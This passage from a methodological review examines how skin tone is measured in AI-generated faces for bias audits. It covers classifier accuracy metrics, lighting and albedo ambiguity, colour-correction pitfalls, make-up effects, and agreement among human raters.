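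Lu tested five later models on 7,299 images, 5,509 of them produced by the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Six annotators labelled the images, and Lu kept only those on which at least four agreed. Two finer scales, Monk's and one with 36 tones, had failed at this stage because annotators agreed on fewer than 30% of the images. Dropping disputed faces makes the labels more reliable but also removes the faces that are hardest to classify.

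The five models gave the correct tone for 40% (LLaVA-NeXT) to 49% (Janus-Pro) of the images, compared with 25% for a conventional method based on the individual typology angle and 17% for guessing. Asking for colour coordinates mostly failed. Offering the six labels worked about as well as asking for a single word, so Lu asked for one word and translated the answers. Lu counted "white" and "Caucasian" as light and "black" as dark, so some answers about race were treated as answers about skin tone.

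The errors tended towards lighter labels overall, but not uniformly. Llama 3.2 labelled many brown faces as dark, often labelled the two middle tones, tan and medium, as brown or light, and often labelled pale faces as light. The middle of the scale therefore lost faces in both directions, which would make a generator's output look more polarised than it is. The translation of answers into labels may have contributed, since a brown-skinned person whom the model describes as "black" gets the label "dark".

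Lu's trained classifier correctly labelled 74% of the images held back for testing. This suggests that the labels are consistent enough to learn, and that a bad test does not fully explain the five models' low scores. But the test images came from the same sources and annotators as the training images. Accuracy fell to 31% on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of dermatology photographs, although it also defines its six categories differently.

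More recent models do better, at least on an easier question. *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could tell if the skin around a burn was light or dark in 153 photographs. They were right 90%, 84% and 92% of the time, respectively. Always answering "light" would have been nearly as accurate as the weakest model, because 81% of the patients had light skin. The models recognised dark skin in 74 to 84% of the cases where doctors had identified it, which is a more useful figure for an audit.

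### Exact and within-one accuracy

Many developers count a label as correct if it is within one step of the reference, because the people who supply the labels often differ by a step themselves. The resulting percentages still make the models look much more accurate than they are.

If answers within one step count as correct, a classifier can label a face with reference tone 5 on the Monk scale as 4, 5 or 6. The lightest and darkest tones each have only two acceptable answers. If all ten tones are equally common, random guessing gives the exact tone 10% of the time and comes within one step 28% of the time. On a six-step scale, the figures are 17% and 44%. A classifier that labelled every face one tone too light, except for faces already at the lightest tone, which it labelled correctly, could score 100% under this rule.

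*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested how well models identified Fitzpatrick types in two collections of videos of real people, counting an answer as correct if it was within one type of the label. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90% and 88%, while three smaller open models scored between 43% and 54%. Because the test used the same number of people for each type, a model that always answered "type III" would be correct for types II, III and IV and score 50%. The three smaller models may therefore have had almost no ability to tell the types apart. They did worst on the darkest skin, with most of their scores for types V and VI at 5% or below, as one would expect if they rarely chose types from the darker half of the scale.

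The classifier used in *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, a study of medical illustrations, also came close to the reference label much more often than it matched it. Its label was within one Fitzpatrick type of a dermatologist's for 90.7% of the pictures but identical for 45.7%. On average, its labels were 0.39 types darker than the dermatologist's. The table compares these results with those of the trained classifiers described above. The last column gives the within-one score for random guessing when all categories are equally common.

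| Classifier | Test images | Steps | Exact | Within one | Guessing, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkinToneNet | Unseen people from its own collection | 10 | 43% | 87% | 28% |
| SkinToneNet | MST-E, Google's Monk scale examples | 10 | 36% | 86% | 28% |
| SkinToneNet | Casual Conversations v2, videos of real people | 10 | 26% | 71% | 28% |
| Lu's classifier | Held-back TrueSkin images | 6 | 74% | 98% | 44% |
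| Lu's classifier | Fitzpatrick17k | 6 | 31% | 79% | 44% |
| Orthopaedic study's classifier | Medical illustrations | 6 | 46% | 91% | 44% |

SkinToneNet is much better than guessing on either measure. The 87% and 43% accuracy figures describe the same labels, and which one matters depends on how the auditor uses the labels. A one-step error hardly affects a comparison between tones 2 and 8, but it matters a great deal if the audit divides the scale into groups and counts the faces in each.

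In their audit of nine image generators, Jin and colleagues merge the ten Monk tones into five pairs, so a one-step error moves a face into the wrong group about half the time. The gender label disagreed with the prompt in 3% of images on average when the prompt specified a gender, while the skin-tone label disagreed in 67% when the prompt specified a group such as "Asian" or "black". The researchers attribute the difference to poor descriptions of skin tone in the generators' training data. That may be part of it, but many of the mismatches could also come from a classifier that is within one tone of the correct label 90% of the time, or from the assumption that a word like "Asian" corresponds to a particular pair of tones.

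### Portraits by income and occupation

Vision-language models can also compare well with human labellers. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared three models with 60 volunteers, then used the best model for an audit. The test images came from MST-E, which contains 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied light and poses. Each model received a photograph and a picture of the Monk scale, and had to answer with a number from 1 to 10. The volunteers, recruited with QR codes in a Munich library and a university building, each labelled 108 images.

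| Labeller | Average error in tones | Exact tone | Correct group of tones (1–3, 4–6 or 7–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% | 71% |
| Best volunteer | 1.20 | 37% | 72% |
| All volunteers | 1.46 | 26% | 59% |

GPT-5 mini had the smallest average error and chose the correct group most often. The best volunteer gave the exact answer slightly more often, but a two-point difference is weak evidence with only 108 images. GPT-4o mini's figures exclude about a quarter of the queries, for which it refused or gave no usable answer. The volunteers were untrained passers-by, so the result does not show that GPT-5 mini would beat experienced annotators. GPT-5 mini's exact score is almost the same as SkinToneNet's on MST-E, so a general-purpose model did about as well as a network trained for the task.

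For the audit, Maurya and colleagues asked three generators for portraits of people in 210 occupations, described as "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". A second version of each prompt also required a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. The prompts produced more than 2,500 usable portraits, which GPT-5 mini labelled.

Low-income prompts produced darker skin than high-income prompts with every generator. The average difference was 1.61 Monk tones for GPT-5 Image Mini, 1.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.79 for Grok 2 Image. Across all three, 96% of the high-income portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale (tones 1 to 5), compared with 69% of the low-income ones. None of Gemini's high-income portraits showed anyone darker than tone 5. The stricter prompts seemed to narrow the income gap a little, but the change could have been due to chance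 for each generator.

The same occupations appear at both income levels, so differences between jobs cannot explain this gap. The paper's ranking of occupations is less reliable. The ten lightest occupations averaged 3.36 and the ten darkest 5.25, with business analysts and pharmacists near the light end and herdsmen and auto rickshaw drivers near the dark end. Each occupation's average comes from only about 12 portraits, and picking the extremes from 210 such averages exaggerates the difference between them. Given how much the portraits vary, chance alone could produce a difference of around one tone between the two groups.

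Some of the job titles also imply a place. The researchers deliberately included local terms such as "boda boda driver", for a motorcycle taxi driver in East Africa, where a dark-skinned driver is hardly a stereotype. "Plumber junior" was among the lightest occupations for all three generators, which doesn't fit a simple division between professional and manual work. The generators also rank differently on the two comparisons. Grok had the smallest income gap but the largest gap between occupations, while GPT-5 Image Mini had the reverse.

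GPT-5 mini labelled skin tone from whole portraits, including any worn clothes or tired expressions that the generator added in response to the word "low". If GPT-5 mini associates signs of poverty with dark skin, it could have labelled poor-looking people too dark, and averaging hundreds of portraits would not remove that error. A difference of more than one and a half tones is probably too large to come from this alone. Measuring the lightness (L*) of the skin in the same portraits would be a simple way to check.

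### From photographs to generated faces

Maurya and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the labeller on photographs but used it on generated faces. This matters partly because the two sets contain different mixes of skin tones. GPT-5 mini's labels for Gemini's high-income portraits average 2.88 and vary so little that at least 80% must be 2, 3 or 4. If those labels are right, a program that answered "3" for every portrait would be within one step of the correct tone at least 80% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten tones, the same program would be within one step 30% of the time. Accuracy measured on one mix of faces therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

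Generated images also differ from photographs in texture and light. *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, a study of dermatology patients, tested one algorithm on clinical photographs and on AI-generated images. Accuracy on the Monk scale was 89 to 92% for the photographs and 84 to 89% for the generated images. Balanced accuracy, which weights every tone equally however common it is, was lower on generated images for faces (58%, compared with 68% on photographs) but higher for arms (75%, compared with 66%). So generated images are not always harder to classify, and an auditor could not have predicted the result for faces from the result for arms.

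The correct label also means something different for generated images. In MST-E and in Matias's collection, the label belongs to a person who appears in several photographs, and a good classifier has to work out that person's tone despite the lighting. A generated person usually exists in a single picture, so the reference label can only record what annotators think the skin would look like in ordinary light.

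Training on generated images removes part of the mismatch but can introduce the generator's stereotypes. When Lu asked FLUX.1-dev for people with pale skin, it tended to draw darker skin if the prompt also mentioned braided hair. It produced pale skin in 49 of 200 images, but in 33 of the 40 whose prompts mentioned snow or night-time. FLUX.1-dev also supplied three quarters of the TrueSkin images. The annotators labelled the skin tone they saw, so the collection can still pair braids with dark skin even when the labels are right. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat braids as evidence of dark skin, and would then mislabel images from any generator that draws braids on people of all skin tones.

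## Lighting, make-up and image style

Light skin in shadow and dark skin in bright light can produce the same pixel colour. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that a person with Monk 10 skin, the darkest tone, may look like Monk 3 in intense light. Make-up and artistic style also change the colour of a generated face, sometimes without changing who viewers think the person is.

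### Skin, light and the pixel

For a matt surface, the colour in an image is roughly

image colour = albedo × illumination

Albedo is the share of incoming light that a surface reflects. The formula applies separately to red, green and blue. Suppose one person's skin reflects 40% of the light and another's reflects 10%. In the same bright light, their skin would have a lightness (L*) of about 70 and 38 respectively. If the first person moves to a spot with a quarter of the light, the camera receives the same amount from both (40% × 25 = 10% × 100), so both have an L* of about 38.

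A pixel's brightness depends on both the light falling on the skin and the skin's albedo, the share of that light it reflects. Doubling the light and halving the albedo gives the same result, so no calculation on a single pixel can tell a person with darker skin in bright light from a person with lighter skin in dim light. The problem affects hue as well as lightness. Pale skin under an orange lamp reflects little blue light, so its pixels resemble those of browner skin under a white lamp.

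### Estimating the light from the scene

People judge light partly from the surroundings, such as a white shirt or a bright sky. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (Feng, Bolkart and colleagues, 2022) describes TRUST, a program that also uses the surroundings to judge the light. Earlier programs used only a cropped face and tended to mistake dark skin for light skin that was poorly lit. One reason was that the most widely used statistical model of faces was based on 200 white people, so the programs treated light skin as more likely.

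In TRUST, one neural network uses the whole picture to estimate the strength and colour of the light. Another predicts the albedo from the cropped face and this estimate, and a third predicts the direction of the light. During training, the software multiplied the predicted albedo by the predicted light and compared the result with the original face. It also penalised the networks for predicting different light on faces in the same picture. If two people stand in the same light, any difference in the colour of their faces must come from their skin. This comparison fails if one of them is in shade, and it helps little if everyone has similar skin. It also can't be made in a portrait of one person, which is what most audits ask a generator to produce.

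Feng and colleagues tested TRUST on 2,163 face images with roughly known albedo, made by rendering 206 three-dimensional head scans in 50 lighting environments. TRUST's error in the individual typology angle (ITA) averaged 13.9°, against 21.4° for the best earlier program. On the darkest skin, its error was 18°, while five of the six earlier programs were wrong by 47° to 84°. The sixth did better on dark skin but was wrong by 95° on the lightest skin. TRUST's training data included rendered faces, which may have helped it on this test. An error of 14° is about the width of one ITA category, so many individual labels would still be wrong.

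When the researchers estimated the light from cropped faces instead of the full scene, the average error rose only from 14.2° to 14.7°, but the standard deviation of the errors across the six skin types rose from 2.6° to 6.6°. Including the surroundings therefore mainly made the errors more even across skin tones, which is useful for audits that compare groups.

*True to Tone* took skin colours from 827 studio portraits, applied them to a virtual character and measured how far the character's ITA was from the portrait's. Using TRUST before grouping the skin's pixels by colour reduced the median error from 25° to 13°, but only from 57° to 37° for the darkest skin. These figures include errors from the rendering software, so they don't measure how well TRUST alone recovers skin tone.

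*DALL-Eval* (2022), an early audit of image generators, tried TRUST on generated faces. Two annotators, trained on Google's examples of the Monk scale, labelled 78 images from Stable Diffusion. Tones estimated by averaging the face's pixels differed from their labels by a mean of 2.93 Monk tones. Using TRUST and converting its albedo to ITA reduced the error to 2.25 tones, which is still large on a ten-tone scale. This method matched the annotators exactly on only 3% of the images and was within one tone on 25%.

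The researchers appear to have used this method for the audit itself, and concluded that all three generators mostly produced tones 5 and 6, with an average between 5.0 and 5.9 for every profession. But if most of the faces had looked like tone 5 or 6 to the annotators, a method that nearly always returns those labels should have agreed with the annotators far more than 3% of the time. At least some of the uniformity must therefore come from the measurement. Bloomberg used another method and found large differences between occupations in images from Stable Diffusion.

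### The same person through different cameras

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, measured how much a person's apparent skin lightness changes between photographs. They photographed 345 volunteers with nine devices on one day, and added older pictures from the same test centre, which had standard office lighting. They also pressed a colourmeter, a device that measures skin under its own lamps, against each person's cheekbones.

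The lightest and darkest measurements of the same person differed by an average of 38 to 39 points of L* (lightness), three times the 13-point difference between the averages for Black and White volunteers. Lightness in the photographs correlated at only 0.45 with the colourmeter readings. For pictures taken on the same day, subtracting each camera's average raised the correlation to 0.78. Using one camera and correcting for a plain grey background raised it to 0.92. Careful photography can therefore work almost as well as the colourmeter, at least for ranking people by lightness.

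Like a camera, a generator may give all its images a characteristic brightness or colour. Howard's team could correct for this by subtracting each device's average, because every device had photographed the same people. An auditor can't do the same with generators. They depict different people, so subtracting their averages would also remove any real difference in the skin tones they produce.

Poor measurement can also make race appear to matter when it doesn't. Howard and colleagues simulated face-recognition scores that depended on lightness, age and gender, but not race. They repeatedly used a standard statistical procedure to select the factors that best explained the scores. When lightness was measured with a colourmeter, the procedure selected lightness 97% of the time and race 17%. When lightness was measured from the varied photographs, it selected lightness only 29% of the time and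 race more than 99%. Race was correlated with the true lightness, so it replaced the badly measured variable. An auditor who records both race and skin tone could make the same mistake about an image generator.

### The skin tone of a person who never existed

An auditor has no reference for the skin tone of a generated face, only the finished pixels. If people disagree about the skin tone in a photograph of a real person, a colourmeter can measure that person's skin. For the rendered heads in Feng's test, the researchers had each scan's skin texture before they added light. TRUST can still estimate an albedo for a generated face, but the estimate only describes skin that could have produced the picture. If the light on the face doesn't match the light in the background, as can happen in generated images, there may be no single correct albedo.

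For a generated face, "skin tone" can mean either the colour on the screen or the tone that viewers attribute to the person after allowing for the light. Thong and colleagues say they measure "apparent skin color", so they make no claim about pigment. Their measure is enough for comparing how dark images look. But to say that a generator depicts felons as darker-skinned people, an auditor needs to know what skin tone viewers attribute to them, since dimmer light could darken the pixels without changing who is depicted. Showing felons in dimmer light may still be a form of stereotyping.

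Asking for neutral light in the prompt may not solve the problem, because the generator draws a new person instead of relighting the same one. Words about lighting could also change that person's skin tone, as mentions of braided hair did for Lu.

Even an accurate albedo would not determine a person's Monk tone. For *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization*, Marquez-Balduque, Rodríguez-Pardo and Lopez-Moreno (2026) photographed 45 people in controlled light and calibrated the camera with a 24-colour chart. Software then matched each person's average skin colour to reference photographs for the Monk scale. The results differed systematically from the tones people had chosen for themselves. The researchers attribute this partly to human perception and partly to the scale, whose reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting.

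### Balestri's audit of neutral prompts

Balestri tried to separate lighting from pigment in his 3,200 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator produced 400 images per prompt at its default settings, and Balestri discarded none of them. The software then did the following:

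1. It evened out the lightness with a method called contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), which adjusts each pixel according to the pixels around it. It then averaged the result equally with the original image.
2. It corrected the colour of the light by treating the brightest pixels outside the face as white and adjusting red, green and blue across the whole image to match.
3. It found the largest face, turned it to a standard position and masked everything except the skin.
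4. It reduced the skin to one colour and matched this to the nearest Monk, PERLA and Fitzpatrick swatches.

A separate program, DeepFace, estimated race, gender and age. It classified 96.9% of the GPT faces and 95.9% of the Gemini faces as White, but the two sets of faces differed in skin tone and, most of all, in gender.

| Prompt | Mean Monk tone, GPT | Mean Monk tone, Gemini | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini |
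|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 3.50 | 4.16 | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 3.52 | 5.14 | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 3.85 | 4.46 | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 3.42 | 4.49 | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Averaged over the four prompts, Gemini's faces were one Monk tone darker than GPT's (4.6 against 3.6), a difference that a count by race would have missed. The gap was widest for "a person", where 71% of Gemini's images were Fitzpatrick type III or darker, compared with 6% of GPT's. Gemini's Monk tones for this prompt hardly varied (standard deviation 0.61), although its Fitzpatrick types were fairly spread out. The Monk swatches may explain this, since Jin and colleagues found that tones 5 and 6 cover most of the colour range.

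The race and skin-tone results are hard to reconcile. DeepFace classified 38 GPT faces as Black, but only four of the 1,600 GPT images received a Fitzpatrick type darker than III. At least 34 of the 38 faces must have received one of the three lightest types. Some Black people have light skin, but this many would be surprising. Either DeepFace misclassified most of the faces or the colour measurements were too light. Looking at the 38 images would probably show which, but Balestri does not discuss the discrepancy.

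### Testing the colour corrections

CLAHE changes lightness (L*), which is most of what a skin-tone scale measures. In its simplest form, equalisation replaces a pixel's lightness with its rank among nearby pixels, so a pixel lighter than 70% of them gets an L* of 70. Skin with an L* of 50 might be lighter than 70% of the surrounding pixels when it is next to black hair and a dark wall, but lighter than only 30% when it is next to a white wall. Averaging the equalised image with the original would then give the same skin an L* of 60 in the first picture and 40 in the second.

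Balestri's version limits the increase in contrast, so the real shifts should be smaller. Their size depends on that limit and on how large an area the software compares. The paper gives neither setting, though the code is public. Equalisation can also make pale and dark faces more similar in brightness, because in an area that contains only skin, it spreads the pixels across the range from dark to light, however bright they were originally.

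White balance has a different weakness. A cream wall in white light can have the same pixels as a white wall in warm light, so the original ambiguity returns in the background. Suppose the brightest background pixels are (255, 230, 200) in red, green and blue, and the software scales the image until they are white. It multiplies green by 1.11 and blue by 1.28. Skin of (200, 150, 120) then becomes (200, 166, 153):

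| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness, L* | 66 | 71 |
| Yellowness, b* | 23 | 11 |
| ITA | 35° (intermediate) | 61° (very light) |

This correction is reasonable if the light was warm, but if the wall was cream, the software has wrongly moved the face up two categories. The grey background in Howard's test worked because the researchers knew its colour, but a generator can put anything behind a face, such as a sunset or a neon sign.

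Balestri argues that uncorrected warm light makes skin measure as darker and so hides how pale the generated faces are. This is plausible, but the paper mentions a comparison of raw and corrected measurements without giving the figures. Balestri checked the corrections by looking at the images, most of which seemed more consistently lit afterwards. The paper reports no comparison between the measured tones and human labels. Even a check as small as the one in *DALL-Eval* could have revealed a large error.

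The corrections are unlikely to have created the overall dominance of light skin, which is very large and also appears in DeepFace's results. The difference of one Monk tone between the generators is less certain, because Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted the apparent tone by more than one tone.

### Blush, warm light and gender

Balestri also reports that women had darker skin than men in the images from both generators. Looking through the images, he noticed that the women often wore blush and other warm-coloured make-up, while the men more often appeared in flat or cool light. The mask removes the lips and eyes but keeps the cheeks, so blush can change the measured colour. He therefore suggests that some of the difference comes from make-up and lighting rather than pigment.

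The explanation is reasonable, but two features of the software make it less likely. The white-balance step should already have removed warm light, so if warm light still makes images of women and men differ, the correction did not fully work. The software can also base its colour measurement on as little as 36% of the skin, so it may miss blush on a small part of the cheeks, though not make-up over the whole face.

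The size of the gender difference is also unclear, because the paper gives no table of skin tone by gender. The figures for each prompt don't consistently support the claim that women had darker skin. GPT produced mostly women only for "someone", the prompt with its lightest average tone. Its darkest average was for "an individual", which produced 92% men. Gemini's results fit the claim better, since its darkest prompt, "a person", produced 99% women. But Gemini's prompts differ so little in gender that something else could easily explain the differences in tone.

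Combining the generators would create a gap in skin tone between men and women even if neither generator made one sex darker than the other. Gemini made most of the women and its faces were darker overall, while GPT made most of the men and its faces were lighter. If every face had its generator's average tone, the women would average 4.3 on the Monk scale and the men 3.7. A sound comparison would therefore use men and women from the same generator and prompt.

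Auditors could test the effect of make-up by adding "no make-up" to half of the prompts, as Maurya and colleagues did in their stricter version. Reporting redness separately from lightness would also help, since blush mainly makes skin redder. Even Howard's colourmeter readings included make-up, because the researchers did not clean the volunteers' skin first.

### Illustrations and stylised images

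Balestri added "photorealistic" to every prompt to discourage illustrations, and the software detected a face in all 3,200 images. His results therefore provide little evidence about what the generators draw when a user asks for a cartoon or a painting.

In paintings, comics and other stylised images, the software may fail to find the skin. Mucher and colleagues located it with a neural network trained on CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs in which each part of the face is labelled. Such a network may miss the edge of a face in a watercolour or count the black outlines of a comic as skin. Programs that place points on a face can go wrong if a character has enormous eyes and almost no nose. Distortion causes similar problems, and *DALL-Eval* left one generator out of its skin-tone audit because that generator's images were too distorted to interpret.

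Even when software correctly finds the skin, the colour it measures may not be meaningful. Matching to the nearest swatch always returns a label, even for a blue alien or a bright yellow cartoon face. An auditor can catch some of these cases by rejecting any face whose colour is too far from every swatch, but this won't help with a painter's brown shadows or a sepia print, whose colours can be close to those of ordinary skin.

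Black-and-white images are a particular problem for ITA. The ordinary formula divides by the yellowness value b*, so it is undefined for a pure grey image, where b* is zero. The version that uses arctan2 gives 90° ("very light") for any L* above 50 and −90° ("dark") for any L* below it. Two faces with L* values of 51 and 49 would look almost identical but be classified at opposite ends of the scale.

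Excluding stylised images avoids these errors but can bias the comparison. If a generator illustrates "a criminal" with police sketches more often than it illustrates "a doctor" with drawings, the audit will exclude more images of criminals, and the people in the remaining photographs may differ from those in the sketches. Auditors should therefore report how many images they excluded for each prompt and have people label a sample of them.

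## Agreement between classifiers and human raters

Researchers usually test a skin-tone classifier by comparing its labels with people's, since a generated face has no real skin to measure. Human judgement also suits the study of discrimination, because people treat each other according to the skin tone they see rather than the one an instrument would measure. But raters often disagree, and their ratings depend partly on things other than skin.

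Dermatologists are not always the best raters of skin tone in images. In a pilot for *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) found that dermatologists tried to judge the skin hidden under clothing, as they might with a patient. Photographers judged the skin in the picture and allowed for the lighting, so the researchers recruited ten photographers, five in India and five in the United States.

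### How closely people agree

The photographers rated people from MST-E, Google's collection of examples for the Monk scale. Ellis Monk, who designed the scale, approved the reference labels, so the researchers could compare the photographers' ratings with his. The photographers saw each person in good light and, a week later, in more difficult light. The median label was within one tone of Monk's for 88.9% of the images among photographers in India and 83.4% among those in the United States. The two groups differed significantly on three images, but chance alone would produce one or two such results in about 36 comparisons.

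A larger test gave clearer evidence of regional differences. Trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines labelled all of MST-E, with five people per country rating each image. Ratings differed systematically between countries, but the median across all of them was within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. The median differed from Monk's label by an average of 0.78 tones, in both good and bad light.

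Schumann's team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the faces. It was at least 0.82 in every country. Such high values depend partly on how varied the faces are. For example, raters' errors might have a standard deviation of one tone, and so a variance of 1. Faces spread evenly over all ten Monk tones have a variance of 8.25, so the intraclass correlation would be 8.25 / 9.25 = 0.89. Faces spread evenly over tones 3 to 5 have a variance of only 0.67, so the correlation would fall to 0.4 with rating errors of the same size.

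Image generators often produce a narrow mix of skin tones, so auditors may need more raters than a test on varied faces suggests. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the average correlation between two raters (*r*) is 0.4, the mean of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the mean of ten has a reliability of 0.87. Studies usually use three raters, but Schumann and colleagues recommend ten for images with difficult lighting, two from each of five regions.

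Exact agreement is much less common than these correlations might suggest. Matias and colleagues had several annotators label 1,000 people, 100 for each Monk tone, following a ten-page protocol. The annotators chose the same tone in 38.8% of cases and were within one tone of each other in 88%. On people it had not seen in training, the classifier SkinToneNet matched the reference label exactly in 43% of cases and was within one tone in 87%, so it agreed with its reference labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

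Better instructions may not remove disagreement between raters. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, three people assigned Fitzpatrick types to nearly 2,000 mugshot-style photographs of Black men, and all three chose the same type for only about a third of them. Showing the raters an example face for each type did not make them more consistent, and correcting the colours so that the grey background matched in every picture helped only slightly.

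### What raters see besides skin

Some errors are systematic. In *Colored Perceptions*, Garcia and Abascal (2016) asked 560 adults in the United States to rate the skin colour of ten faces using a palette of eleven colours, which stayed on the screen next to each face. In a pretest, people had been about equally likely to see each face as White or Hispanic. The researchers randomly gave each face a Hispanic or non-Hispanic name, such as Ricardo or Richard.

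Raters gave the same faces an average skin-tone rating of 3.71 with Hispanic names and 3.45 with non-Hispanic names, where higher means darker. The difference was 0.37 tones for men's faces and 0.16 for women's. Garcia and Abascal describe the overall result as a quarter of raters choosing one tone darker, although the average would be the same if every rater shifted slightly. The Hispanic names also suggested a lower social class, so the experiment cannot show whether ethnicity or class caused the effect.

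A quarter of a tone is small compared with the disagreement between raters, whose ratings of a typical face had a standard deviation of about 1.4 tones. But adding raters reduces only the random disagreement, not any bias they share.

Wealth and gender seem to have similar effects. *Gender, Socioeconomic Status, and Perceptions of Skin Color*, a conference paper from August 2026, compares interviewers' ratings of about 7,000 Mexicans with colourmeter readings. Among people with the same reading, interviewers saw richer people as lighter than poorer ones and women as lighter than men. Human labels could therefore exaggerate a generator's bias against poor people, as GPT-5 mini's labels might have in the audit of portraits by income. Auditors should at least hide the prompt from their raters, since the word "felon" might influence them as the names did. Worn clothes and other signs of poverty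 in the images are harder to hide.

Raters may also agree with each other because they share expectations about what people of each race look like. In an experiment for *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 people in the United States to mark the lightest and darkest plausible tone for each image on a continuous scale. The distance between the two marks showed how uncertain each person was. Raters agreed more about portraits than about medical images of skin that did not show a whole face. *Skin Deep* suggests that a face gives raters more context, including apparent race. If so, some of the agreement comes from those shared expectations, but this remains a guess because the two sets of images differed in other ways too.

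Overall, human raters marked narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light than when it ran from light to dark. Agreement did not differ significantly between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Raters' own skin tone had no significant effect either, but this was a weak test because 78% of them were White.

Few researchers report enough about their skin-tone labels for others to assess them. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used such labels. Only nine described the labelling process in detail, analysed the uncertainty of the labels and reported how many images had each tone. Four papers used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as skin-tone categories.

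### How much disagreement is too much

Since people disagree with each other, a classifier should not have to match every rater exactly. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) proposes the fairer test of whether a method disagrees with experts more than the experts disagree among themselves. The researchers had three dermatologists assign Fitzpatrick types to 320 textbook images of skin conditions, then compared these labels with those from online crowds and from software using the individual typology angle (ITA).

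The crowds' skin-tone labels correlated with the dermatologists' about as strongly as the dermatologists' labels correlated with each other. The software's correlations were significantly weaker. In a follow-up with 140 other images, the crowds' labels were again close to the experts' when crowd members mostly agreed with each other, but could differ significantly when they did not. An auditor can therefore use disagreement within the crowd to decide which images need an expert.

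Colour measurement can do much better under controlled conditions. In the study of Black men's photographs, ITA labels matched the raters' consensus for 55 to 56% of the images and came within one type for at least 96%. Two of the raters agreed with each other about as closely. But the researchers had changed the ITA category limits to suit these photographs, because the usual limits separated the raters' types poorly. Software can therefore reproduce human categories after calibration, but the same limits may not work on another collection.

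### Testing CASCo on 3,000 portraits

Rejón tested CASCo, which matches face colours to the eleven-tone PERLA palette, on 3,000 official portraits of Mexican legislators. Conditions were favourable because every portrait had a white background and similar lighting. RacismoMX, an anti-racist organisation, shared an online survey in which people who had lived in Mexico for at least ten years chose the closest PERLA colour for each face. The survey received 367 responses, which gave each portrait three to seven ratings. Rejón averaged each portrait's ratings and rounded to the nearest whole tone.

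The rounded average may be a tone that no rater chose. Ratings of 3, 4 and 7, for example, average 4.67, which rounds to 5. Even so, the average of several ratings is usually a steadier reference than one person's rating.

Rejón reports eight agreement statistics, which range from almost no agreement to high agreement. To see how this can happen, suppose people give five faces the tones 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and software gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The software puts the faces in the right order but rates each one two tones too dark. The table compares this example with CASCo's results.

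| Statistic | Five example faces | CASCo and the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 5.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | 0.015 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| Fleiss' kappa, quadratic weights | 0.33 | 0.270 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 | 0.491 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.85 | 0.791 |

CASCo's exact agreement is 5.2%, lower than the 9% expected from picking one of the eleven tones at random. Its labels could still be useful, since the software in the example ranks the faces perfectly even though it never matches the raters.

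**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the agreement two raters would reach if each used every label as often as before but assigned them without regard to the face. In the example it is 0.12, so κ = (0 − 0.12) / 0.88 = −0.14. CASCo's kappa of 0.015 is statistically significant, but with 3,000 portraits even trivial agreement would be significant.

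The same figures show that CASCo and the coders used the palette differently. A kappa of 0.015 with 5.2% exact agreement implies chance agreement of about 3.8%. If CASCo had used each of the eleven tones as often as the coders did, chance agreement would have been at least 9%. Most likely, one of them tended to give darker labels than the other, as in the example, but Rejón doesn't report which.

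**Quadratic weights** give partial credit when labels differ, with more credit for closer tones. On an eleven-tone scale, the credit for labels *d* tones apart is 1 − (*d*/10)², which is 0.99 for one tone, 0.96 for two and 0.75 for five. These weights raise CASCo's kappa to 0.245, which is still low. Rejón also reports a low value, 0.375, for Lin's concordance coefficient. The two statistics should be practically identical when both use the same whole-number labels, so the calculations may have used different versions of the data, or one may contain an error.

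**Spearman's correlation** compares only the order of the faces from light to dark, so it does not change if a classifier rates every face lighter or darker by the same amount. CASCo's correlation of 0.491 is moderate. If both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve, CASCo would order two randomly chosen portraits the same way as the coders about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

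Rejón also reports a Kendall's W of 0.7455 and calls it "substantial". With only two sets of ratings, W is Spearman's correlation on another scale: (1 + 0.491) / 2 = 0.7455. Two unrelated rankings would give 0.5. Kendall's W therefore adds no evidence that CASCo agrees with people better than the moderate correlation suggests.

### Why kappa is low and AC2 is high

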